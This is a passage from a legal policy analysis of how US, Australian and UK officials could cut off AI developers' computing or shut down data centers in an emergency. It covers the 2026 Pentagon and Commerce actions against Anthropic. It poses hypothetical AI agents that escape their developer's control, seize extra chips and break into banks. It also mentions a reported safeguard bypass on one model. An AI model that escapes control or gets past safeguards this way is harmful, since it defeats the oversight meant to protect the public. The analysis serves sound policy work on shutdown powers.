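The rule would not help against a Korean developer training a dangerous model in Japan if the developer had no Chinese parent and did no work for restricted companies. BIS can also notify a single company that a specified transfer needs a license, but under this rule the reason must be a risk that the chips will serve restricted customers, not that a model might escape its developer's control. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for "keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole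 China Was Exploiting* (2026), but a developer with good intentions can also lose control of a model.

The rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented from them. A Chinese developer that lost access to chips in Malaysia could try to rent some in Ohio, unless another law stopped it. The dormant 2024 proposal would at least have required the Ohio provider to verify the developer's identity.

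BIS could use license conditions to make the rule more useful in an emergency. A license to serve a large restricted customer could require the data center to keep an engineer on call, record which machines were running the customer's main jobs, and practice stopping those jobs without damaging other customers' work. It could also require the data center to suspend a named job as soon as BIS asked. An operator that accepted these terms would find it harder to argue later that BIS had no authority over the service, but the conditions would apply only to customers that needed a license.

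## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The November export rule hardly affects an American developer that trains its models in the United States. But earlier in the year, the government acted twice against one such developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block foreigners from using two of its models. Taken literally, the Defense Department's first announcement would have cut Anthropic off from most of the chips it rents. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take both models offline for every customer, though neither agency ordered anyone to switch off chips.

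### The Pentagon's announcement and its formal letters

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

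About an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." This covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, although the post named no contractors. It made no exception for business unrelated to defense.

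The formal documents were much narrower, covering what the Pentagon buys directly or through its contractors. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each relying on a different statute. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its petition challenging the second letter, Anthropic (2026) quoted the letter as applying to the use of the company's products in "covered procurements".

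Government lawyers later confirmed the narrow reading, agreeing at a hearing in March that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude in their other business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. They eventually conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity". Hegseth's post had told the cloud companies to end all dealings with Anthropic, but the formal designations restricted only the use of its products in government work. He had still not withdrawn the post when the court ruled in August.

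### Why the broad ban threatened Anthropic's computing

Renting out chips is a commercial activity, so under Hegseth's post Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other providers would each have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic probably spends far more on computing than the value of the Pentagon's joint cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which is at most $9 billion over several years. But the providers have other government contracts, and few large companies want to defy the defense secretary. If they had dropped Anthropic, it would have struggled to replace them, because most of the largest owners of AI chips do business with the military.

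The ban would have been a very crude way to stop a dangerous system, because it would have ended nearly all of Anthropic's work. It was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, which required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

No provider appears to have cut off Anthropic's access to chips before Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on March 26. She later pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban without a formal order, by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Like other informal pressure on providers, this would be hard for a provider to prove and even harder for Anthropic.

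The formal designations did not threaten Anthropic's access to chips in this way, because they restrict what the government buys from Anthropic. Even if a designation survived every appeal, Anthropic could still rent as much computing as it could afford from suppliers such as Amazon.

### Two courts and two statutes

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.

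The designation also had procedural flaws. The statute requires the secretary to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

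The government had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. An official who wanted to cut off one of those models would therefore have to go to the Pentagon or the contractor running it.

The March injunction in California left the other designation in place. Within hours, Michael wrote that the designation was still "in full force and effect", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Challenges under § 4713 go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. That court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

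The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks counted as manipulation even without a bad motive. He wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements, and that it had needed to act before hearing from the company.

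Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, because otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. Her reading seems closer to what people normally mean by a supply-chain risk, but the majority could point out that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "adversary" in the other.

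On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the Pentagon's procedure a "sham process" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

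The § 4713 designation remains in force, and contractors are barred from using Claude "as part of the performance of" a contract that carries the restriction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that whether the restriction covers a contractor's administrative work will depend on the case. Some cautious contractors may drop Claude entirely.

The D.C. Circuit's reading could also discourage cloud providers from preparing for emergencies. The National Law Review warns that a software company could now count as a supply-chain risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A provider that built a reliable way to suspend AI systems would have the same kind of power over its government customers. It might want the Pentagon to promise that providers won't lose one agency's business for building a capability that another agency requested.

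The two courts also disagreed about urgency. Judge Lin saw no emergency that justified acting against an American company without notice. The D.C. Circuit thought there was one, and noted that a war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. An official with evidence of a dangerous training run could probably convince either court that the matter was urgent more easily than Hegseth, who had set the deadline himself.

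### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

An is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it, whereas export rules usually apply to everyone who ships a particular kind of item. In the letter, BIS tells the company that a specified transfer now needs a license, usually because of the risk posed by who will receive the item or how they will use it. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first, so it can act within a day. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published general restrictions.

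On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had to get a license before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group.

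The government was worried about hacking. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. People who knew the method might get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If that was right, the government had good reason to act before foreign intelligence agencies learned the method. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

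Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreigners. An internet address may show which country a user is in but not the user's citizenship, and export law generally treats permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so even a passport would not always show whether a user counted as foreign. Many users also reached the models through other companies' software. An American bank might have built Fable into a program that its foreign employees used, and Anthropic would have seen only the bank's account. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, running.

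It is less clear whether access also ended on the cloud platforms that resell Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that all customers had lost access, which should have included those who bought it through a cloud company. But Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models, so the firm did not assume the shutdown was complete. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, which may not control a model that a cloud company serves. An official who wanted to be certain that access had ended would therefore have had to contact the cloud companies too.

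On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply Mythos to a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable, the public version. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days after the first letter, on June 30.

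Anthropic could no longer sell two products, but the chips kept running throughout. The order did not stop it from using the same machines for other models or for training.

### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute, allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It supports the government's method because it specifically mentions telling a person that an export needs a license. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and it is unclear whether Commerce had identified AI models that way.

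The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach a military intelligence agency in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for this concern. It objects that the provision concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. A Canadian accountant using Fable, for example, posed little risk of passing it to Russian military intelligence. The government could answer that nobody can tell from an account where its output will end up, but on that reasoning the provision would have almost no limits.

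Mayer Brown also questions whether there was an export at all. Customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. BIS had advised since 2009 that such remote access was not an export, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over it, was still before Congress. The export rule of November 2026 avoids part of this problem because it regulates chips that are already abroad, whereas the June letter involved no such physical item.

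Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order, apparently before any court had ruled, so the legal questions remain open. Anthropic obeyed at once, though it disagreed with the government's assessment.

### Sending a letter to a cloud provider

BIS could send an is-informed letter to a cloud provider as well as to a developer. The easiest case is a provider that serves a finished model through its own platform. If giving foreigners access to a model is an export, the provider is exporting the model, and a letter could require it to get a license. The provider might have to turn the model off for everyone, for the same reasons as Anthropic. BIS would have a stronger case if the provider was about to copy the weights to a data center abroad, since that is an export in the ordinary sense.

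A letter about raw computing would be harder to defend. If a developer in Singapore rents chips in Ohio, the chips never leave the United States, so BIS could hardly call the rental an export. But another part of the export regulations lets BIS restrict services as well as goods, by requiring Americans to get a license before they support foreign military intelligence or the development of weapons of mass destruction. BIS could use that power to make the Ohio provider stop serving a Chinese military intelligence agency, but not to cut off the Singaporean developer merely because its model was dangerous.

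If an American developer were training the dangerous model in Ohio, with only American engineers and no access from abroad, an is-informed letter could not lawfully stop the run. Export law applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, and BIS's power over in-country transfers covers only transfers within foreign countries. The official could forbid the developer to send the finished model abroad, but training in Ohio could continue.

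A more realistic developer would employ foreign engineers. Giving them access to controlled technology can count as an export to their home countries, so a letter could require licenses for them, as the June letter did. The developer might have to take half its team off the project immediately. That could slow or even interrupt a large run, since engineers have to watch for faults and restart failed machines. But the Americans on the team could legally continue, and a careful developer would soon arrange its work so that they could do it alone.

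### The Defense Production Act and the queue for chips

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. Judge Lin noted that his two threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. President Biden had used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models.

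The act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so the government could probably use it to obtain cloud capacity by placing a "rated order". The provider would generally have to accept the order and fill it before its ordinary contracts, and if it had no spare chips it would have to take some from other customers. The statute protects companies from damages for complying, so a developer that lost its chips this way would have little chance of suing the provider successfully, unlike one whose provider had cut it off after a telephone call from the government.

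Suppose a provider has 200,000 chips and rents 100,000 of them to the developer that worries the official. If the government orders 60,000 chips for military work, the provider might take them all from other customers and let the dangerous run continue. The government could order more than 100,000, which would force the provider to take some from the developer, but it would have to pay for them all and have a real defense use for them. A judge who learned that the chips were sitting idle would probably conclude that the government had misused the act.

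The act also contains a stronger and rarely used power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop using a resource for one purpose to free it for another. This is the closest the act comes to a cutoff power, but it is meant for shortages that threaten national defense, not for stopping dangerous activity. If the official's only reason for taking the chips was that the model was unsafe, neither power would properly apply. If the government did need the chips, the developer could save a checkpoint and continue on any machines the government had not taken.

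## Australia's power to direct data-center operators

In December 2021, Australia's Parliament added Part 3A to the country's critical infrastructure law. In a serious incident, it lets the government demand information from a company, order it to do or stop doing something, or send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, to work on the company's computers. This comes much closer than any of the American powers to letting an official order a data center to disconnect a machine because it is doing harm. A British bill would create a comparable power of direction. The current text of the Australian law, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), dates from June 4, 2026.

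### What the minister must decide

The minister for home affairs personally authorizes all three measures, on an application from the department's secretary, its top official. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has had or is likely to have a "relevant impact" on at least one critical infrastructure asset. A relevant impact is a direct or indirect effect on the asset's availability, integrity or reliability, or on the confidentiality of its information. The minister must also be satisfied that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's defense, national security, or social or economic stability, and that no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

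Until December 20, 2024, the incident also had to be a "cyber security incident", which must involve unauthorized access to, changes to, or interference with computers. Amendments that took effect that day extended the first two measures to incidents of any kind, so a flood or a fire can now qualify. ASD can still intervene only in a cyber security incident. The amendments also let the minister skip the serious-prejudice test if the incident relates to a declared national emergency.

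The widening matters for AI because a customer that rents chips is entitled to use them, so a dangerous system could run on them without any unauthorized access to the provider's machines. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, which gives the minister some discretion over what counts as one.

An authorization lasts up to 20 days. The minister can issue another as soon as it expires, but must consider how many there have already been. The minister must also revoke an authorization that is no longer needed. If paperwork would take too long, the secretary can apply and the minister can agree by telephone, so the whole process could fit into one evening. They must make written records within 48 hours.

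### Information-gathering directions

The minister gives a general authorization for information-gathering directions if they are likely to help the response, and the secretary then decides what to ask. The secretary must have reason to believe the company has information that may help officials decide whether to use a power under the Act. The request must be proportionate and technically feasible, but the Act sets no separate test of necessity. The secretary must consult the company first unless the delay would defeat the direction's purpose.

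In an AI emergency, the secretary could ask a cloud provider which customer was using a group of machines and for how long, but could not make the provider intercept the customer's communications. The civil penalty for withholding information that a provider is able to give is up to 150 penalty units, or A$49,500 at the November 2024 rate of A$330 a unit. Courts can generally impose up to five times as much on a company.

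The company must answer even if the information incriminates it, but in most proceedings its answer is not admissible as evidence against it. Part 3A does not protect the company if a customer sues it for handing over the information, although it does under the other two measures.

### Action directions

An action direction is the measure most likely to stop an AI system. It requires a company to do, or refrain from doing, a specified act within a specified time. For example, it could require a provider to disconnect particular servers within an hour or to stop running a named customer's jobs. The secretary issues the direction and must use the exact wording the minister approved.

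Before authorizing a direction, the minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The direction must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. To decide whether it is proportionate, the minister must consider how it would affect the company's activities and the functioning of the asset, as well as the wider consequences of compliance. The company gets a copy of the draft authorization and 24 hours to comment, unless waiting would make the direction ineffective. Another minister has to agree only if the direction makes the company disclose personal information.

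Breaching a direction is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, 120 penalty units or both, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply. The maximum fine for a company would be about A$198,000 at the 2024 rate. A provider renting out 50,000 chips at US$2 an hour each would earn that much in less than two hours. The threat of prison should worry its managers more, though prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person was responsible.

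A company that complies with a direction in good faith is immune from claims for damages, as are its staff, other companies in its group and contractors that help it comply. A developer therefore could not successfully sue an Australian provider for cutting it off, although an American court hearing a claim under an American contract might not apply the Australian immunity.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD 2026) considers the existing power broad enough to deal with many of the problems for which the government wants new powers.

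### Intervention requests

If an action direction would not be a practical and effective response, the minister can authorize the secretary to ask ASD to act on the company's systems. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree, but can do so orally. The companies responsible for the asset must collectively be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The same tests of necessity, proportionality and technical feasibility apply, as do the 24-hour consultation and its exception for urgency.

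The Act allows ASD to access a computer, change how it works, copy or delete its data and programs, disconnect it from a network, or remove it from the building. These powers would let ASD delete a model's weights from a provider's machines, but not copies held elsewhere. ASD may not take "offensive cyber action" against whoever caused the incident.

Approved ASD staff can require a company to let them into its premises and to help them. A company that refuses faces a civil penalty of up to 150 penalty units, and police can then use reasonable force against property but not people. A company that helps in good faith gets the same immunity from damages as one that obeys an action direction. ASD's staff are immune from civil and criminal liability. Within three months after the period for its work ends, ASD must report on what it did and how well it worked.

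### Review and disclosure

A company normally challenges a federal decision under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*, which created Part 3A, excluded all three measures from review under that Act. The company can still argue in the High Court or the Federal Court that the minister exceeded their statutory powers. This challenge is narrower, and judges would probably be slow to suspend a direction during an emergency.

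If a measure amounts to an acquisition of a company's property, the government owes the company reasonable compensation. Australian courts usually require that someone gain property, not just that the owner lose the use of it, so the company might get no compensation for chips left idle for 20 days.

Most of the oversight comes afterwards. The minister must send each authorization to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog, within 48 hours, and the secretary must report every direction and request to a parliamentary committee.

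Nobody appears to have publicly described a use of Part 3A. AICD wrote in May 2026 that it understood the "Ministerial directions powers" had never been used, but it was responding to a consultation about an older power in Part 3 of the Act, so it may not have meant Part 3A. The department's annual report must include the number of authorizations given but need not name the companies. Revealing an authorization without permission can be an offense if disclosure would harm national security or commercial interests.

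### Which data centers the Act covers

A data center in Australia is a critical infrastructure asset if a commercial provider owns or operates it and knowingly uses it "wholly or primarily" to store or process "business critical data" for certain customers. These customers are federal, state and territory governments, public bodies set up by statute, and companies responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as large banks. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run critical infrastructure.

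If a private company in Sydney stores the medical records of two million patients for a state health department and does little else, its data center passes every part of the test. If the department were one small customer among hundreds, the data center as a whole would probably fail the "primarily" test, but the servers reserved for the department could still qualify because the Act counts a single computer as an asset. A data center owned by the federal government would fall outside the definition unless the minister included it by rule or declaration.

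A data center in Melbourne that rents 50,000 chips to a private AI developer would not be a critical infrastructure asset, because the developer is neither a government body nor responsible for critical infrastructure. This is so even if the developer is training a model on text from the internet, which may well contain personal information about more than 20,000 people. The data center would be a critical infrastructure asset if a large bank rented the chips to train a model on its customers' records. If the bank owned the cluster, the cluster could count as part of the bank's own critical asset under another of the 2024 amendments, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024).

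The minister can also privately declare an asset critical, normally after giving the company 28 days to respond, or less in an emergency. But the asset must be "critical to" Australia's stability, defense or national security, and there must be a risk in the public knowing its status. A data center used for a dangerous training run may not meet the first condition, because the run could threaten Australia even if Australia does not depend on the data center.

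The Act can still reach the Melbourne data center through a wider category called "critical infrastructure sector assets", which covers anything that relates to one of eleven sectors, including commercial data storage and processing. Once an incident has affected a critical infrastructure asset somewhere in Australia, the minister can authorize all three measures against a sector asset too. The order can go to the company that owns the chips or to the one that manages the building. A developer that trains only its own models on its own machines might fall outside even this category, since it sells no computing.

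### Objections from cloud companies

Cloud providers generally resist government control of their systems unless they cannot recover from an incident themselves, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis*. Officials who don't know a provider's systems might mismanage the recovery and prolong an outage. Governments could also use their access to read data that would otherwise require a warrant, or to mount offensive operations. A poorly secured entry point could let in attackers. Carnegie adds that it is often unclear what would trigger an intervention, which agency would carry it out and when it would end.

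In a 2020 consultation paper quoted by Carnegie, the Australian government said it would use emergency powers only against immediate and serious cyber threats. It promised "robust checks and balances" and said the main purpose was to help companies defend their own networks. Part 3A addresses several of the objections by naming the agency, listing what it may do and setting a time limit. The risk of mismanagement remains, though it is smaller when ASD only has to stop a system than when it has to repair one. Disconnecting the wrong machines in a shared data center could still take a hospital's records offline.

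The government has described its directions as a last resort, and the conditions in Part 3A support that. The older power, in section 32, lets the minister direct the owner or operator of a critical infrastructure asset if there is a risk to security, without waiting for an incident, but its conditions are even stricter. The minister must first try to negotiate, confirm that no other regulatory system would work, and obtain an adverse security assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) says these conditions were meant to reassure companies that the minister would not issue a direction as a first step.

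The government now wants to relax some of the conditions on using section 32. According to the law firm Ashurst, it believes that the ASIO assessment and the search for another regulatory system have hindered the section's use. In its 2026 consultation paper, the Department of Home Affairs argued that "reactive measures are not enough" and that it must be able to act before a threat emerges. The technology industry's association, AIIA (2026), supported the government's aim. The Governance Institute wanted to keep the last-resort principle, with an exception for cases such as imminent threats to critical assets.

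### An AI that harms others from a healthy data center

Suppose an AI agent on the Melbourne chips breaks into the payment systems of several large Australian banks. The data center is working normally and the developer has paid its bill. The incident can still meet the Act's trigger, because it can affect any critical infrastructure asset, not just the host. The banks' systems qualify, and disrupted payments could seriously damage economic stability. If the provider refused to act because its own machines were working, that would help show that it was unwilling to take reasonable steps. The minister could then authorize an order to disconnect the agent that evening.

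Sending in ASD would raise an extra legal question. A cyber security incident requires access that "a person" is not entitled to cause. If the developer had lost control of the agent, government lawyers would have to argue that the developer caused the break-ins by running it. They would probably succeed, because the Act does not require the person to have intended the access.

The agent would not meet the trigger if it defrauded thousands of pensioners and small shops without affecting the banks' systems or any other critical infrastructure. It also would not meet the trigger if it attacked only hospitals in Japan, because critical infrastructure assets generally have to be in Australia. The minister could not use Part 3A against the data center in either case, however serious the harm.

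A training run that has not yet hurt anyone is harder still to stop. The minister can act on an imminent incident, so evidence that the model was about to attack the electricity grid might be enough. If the developer's engineers had found only that the model was deceptive and unusually good at hacking, the minister would struggle to identify an imminent incident or the infrastructure it was likely to affect.

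## The UK bill on data centers and the proposed AI shutdown power

Britain has no law like Australia's Part 3A, but its government may soon have a power to direct large data centers. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would let a minister order a regulated company to do or stop doing something because of a risk to national security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to add to the bill an explicit power to shut down dangerous AI systems and the data centers running them. The government rejected their proposal in September 2026, then proposed its own amendment on AI in October.

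The Bill does not appear to have become law yet. The government introduced it on November 12, 2025, and it has passed the Commons and reached report stage in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The Lords must still give it a third reading, and the Commons must agree to the Lords' changes before it can receive royal assent.

Until then, ministers facing an AI emergency might have to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary regulations if existing laws would be inadequate or too slow to deal with an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of money or energy. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and confiscate property, so they could presumably require a data center to cut off a customer. A senior minister can make them alone if the usual royal order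 would take too long, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a minister might hesitate to use it against one company's computers.

### Which data centers the Bill covers

The Bill would extend 2018 regulations that impose cybersecurity duties on companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) says the Bill would add data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a data center that serves only the company that runs it.

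The lower threshold is about the power that 758 H100s draw, which is the number of chips in the US export rule. A developer that trained models on its own machines could have about 7,000 H100s and stay below the higher threshold. At 35% of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, less than half of President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

Ministers chose the thresholds with outages in mind. The government said the thresholds would capture data centers "whose disruption could have the greatest impact" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). But a small data center whose failure hardly anyone would notice could still host an agent that attacks half the country's banks.

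The government proposed that Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversee data centers. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems and report incidents to Ofcom. They would also have to give their regulator key details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). These details would help an official find the right operator but wouldn't show who was renting its chips.

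The 2018 regulations already cover cloud providers, which answer to the Information Commissioner. A rented cluster could therefore have one regulator for the building and another for the cloud service. This split might matter less in an emergency, because ministers hold the power to issue national security directions.

### Whether a direction could stop a customer's workload

Clause 43 of the Bill contains the power of direction, which covers risks to national security from a "security or operational compromise" of the computer systems behind essential activities. Any direction must be necessary and proportionate. In the Bill as introduced, a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a large cloud provider, this maximum would be much higher than Australia's fines.

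The clause does not mention AI or customers' workloads. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud provider in Slough, west of London, and uses them to run an AI agent that breaks into British banks' systems. Those systems are clearly compromised, but the minister would need to direct the provider, whose machines are working normally.

A change the government proposed in September could make this harder. Under the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the compromised system would have to be one that the directed company itself uses or relies on for an essential activity or essential goods or services, or a system associated with one. The government described this as a drafting change, but it might still let the provider argue that the minister should direct the banks instead.

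Government lawyers could reply that the agent has compromised the provider's machines too. The amendments define a compromise to include "unauthorised access to, interference with or exploitation of" a system. If the agent has escaped its developer's control and taken over more chips than the developer rented, its actions easily fit this definition. If the developer is knowingly running the agent on chips it has paid for, the lawyers would have to find a reason to call that use unauthorized. They might find one in the provider's acceptable-use policy, since most such policies forbid hacking.

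The government would have more trouble justifying a direction to stop a training run that had not yet attacked anything. Its best argument might be that a model skilled at hacking endangers the cluster it is training on. British judges usually give ministers a lot of latitude on national security, so a provider that received such a direction would probably obey first and challenge it later. But an official could not be sure of this in advance, and the provider's lawyers might spend hours disputing what "compromise" means.

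The September amendments would also let ministers extend clause 43 to companies outside the cybersecurity regulations. To qualify, a company would have to carry out an activity that the minister considers essential to the economy or daily life, or supply something on which such an activity depends. A company whose AI ran hospital appointments might qualify, but a developer with one unreleased model and no customers probably would not. In an urgent case, the minister could make the necessary regulations without Parliament's prior approval, but they would expire after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

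Another of these amendments would let a minister issue "vendor-related directions" that stop a company from using a supplier's goods or services, whether or not the supplier is in Britain. An energy company might have to remove a foreign AI model from its control room, for example. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, a peer who has long worked on AI, as saying that companies might have to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them. But these directions go to the company using the technology, so even if they kept a dangerous model out of British power stations, its developer could still run it for other customers.

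### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported Sobel's proposal, new clause 12, as did ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that it used or deployed. Ministers would have had to write these regulations before they could use the powers.

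The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- One or more of the computer systems protected by the Bill had suffered a security or operational compromise.
- The use or operation of an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously.
- The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning that it was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

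The agent in Slough might meet all three conditions if it threatened to stop payments across the country. But the clause covered only AI systems made available to "a substantial number" of people in Britain, or to those who provide or operate essential services. An agent that a developer ran for its own purposes might not be covered, however much damage it did.

The definition would also exclude most models still in training. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would help if the government believed that somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text does not really support him, because a model being trained in secret would be available to hardly anyone, and the minister would have to point to an existing compromise. The clause mentioned superintelligent AI only among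 the dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report to Parliament every six months.

Sobel's clause was better on preparation. The regulations would have had to make data-center operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, and to set up secure communications for the minister's use. Operators would also have had to practice receiving an order and carrying it out safely. Under clause 43, a willing operator might not know how to turn off one customer's jobs without affecting the others.

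A hacker who gained control of a British shutdown system could use it to disable a data center. MPs raised a similar concern about imported technology in the June Commons debate on the Bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that they worried about "kill switches", and that one MP described buses in Norway and Denmark that their Chinese manufacturer might have been able to disable. Secure communications would reduce the risk of hacking, and an operator could also require its own staff to confirm an order before any machine stopped.

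After a shutdown, the data center could not have resumed operations until it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. The clause did not specify who would decide whether those measures were good enough, or how long a shutdown could last, whereas Australia's authorizations expire after at most 20 days. These gaps would matter to a data center's other customers if a minister closed the whole site because of one customer's agent. The clause also did not require the minister to try shutting down the AI system alone first.

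Breaking the regulations on equipment, exercises and restarting would have been a crime. The clause did not expressly make it a crime to refuse the shutdown order, although ministers could probably have closed that gap through the regulations. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing one of these crimes, or was about to, officials could themselves have closed the premises or turned off the systems.

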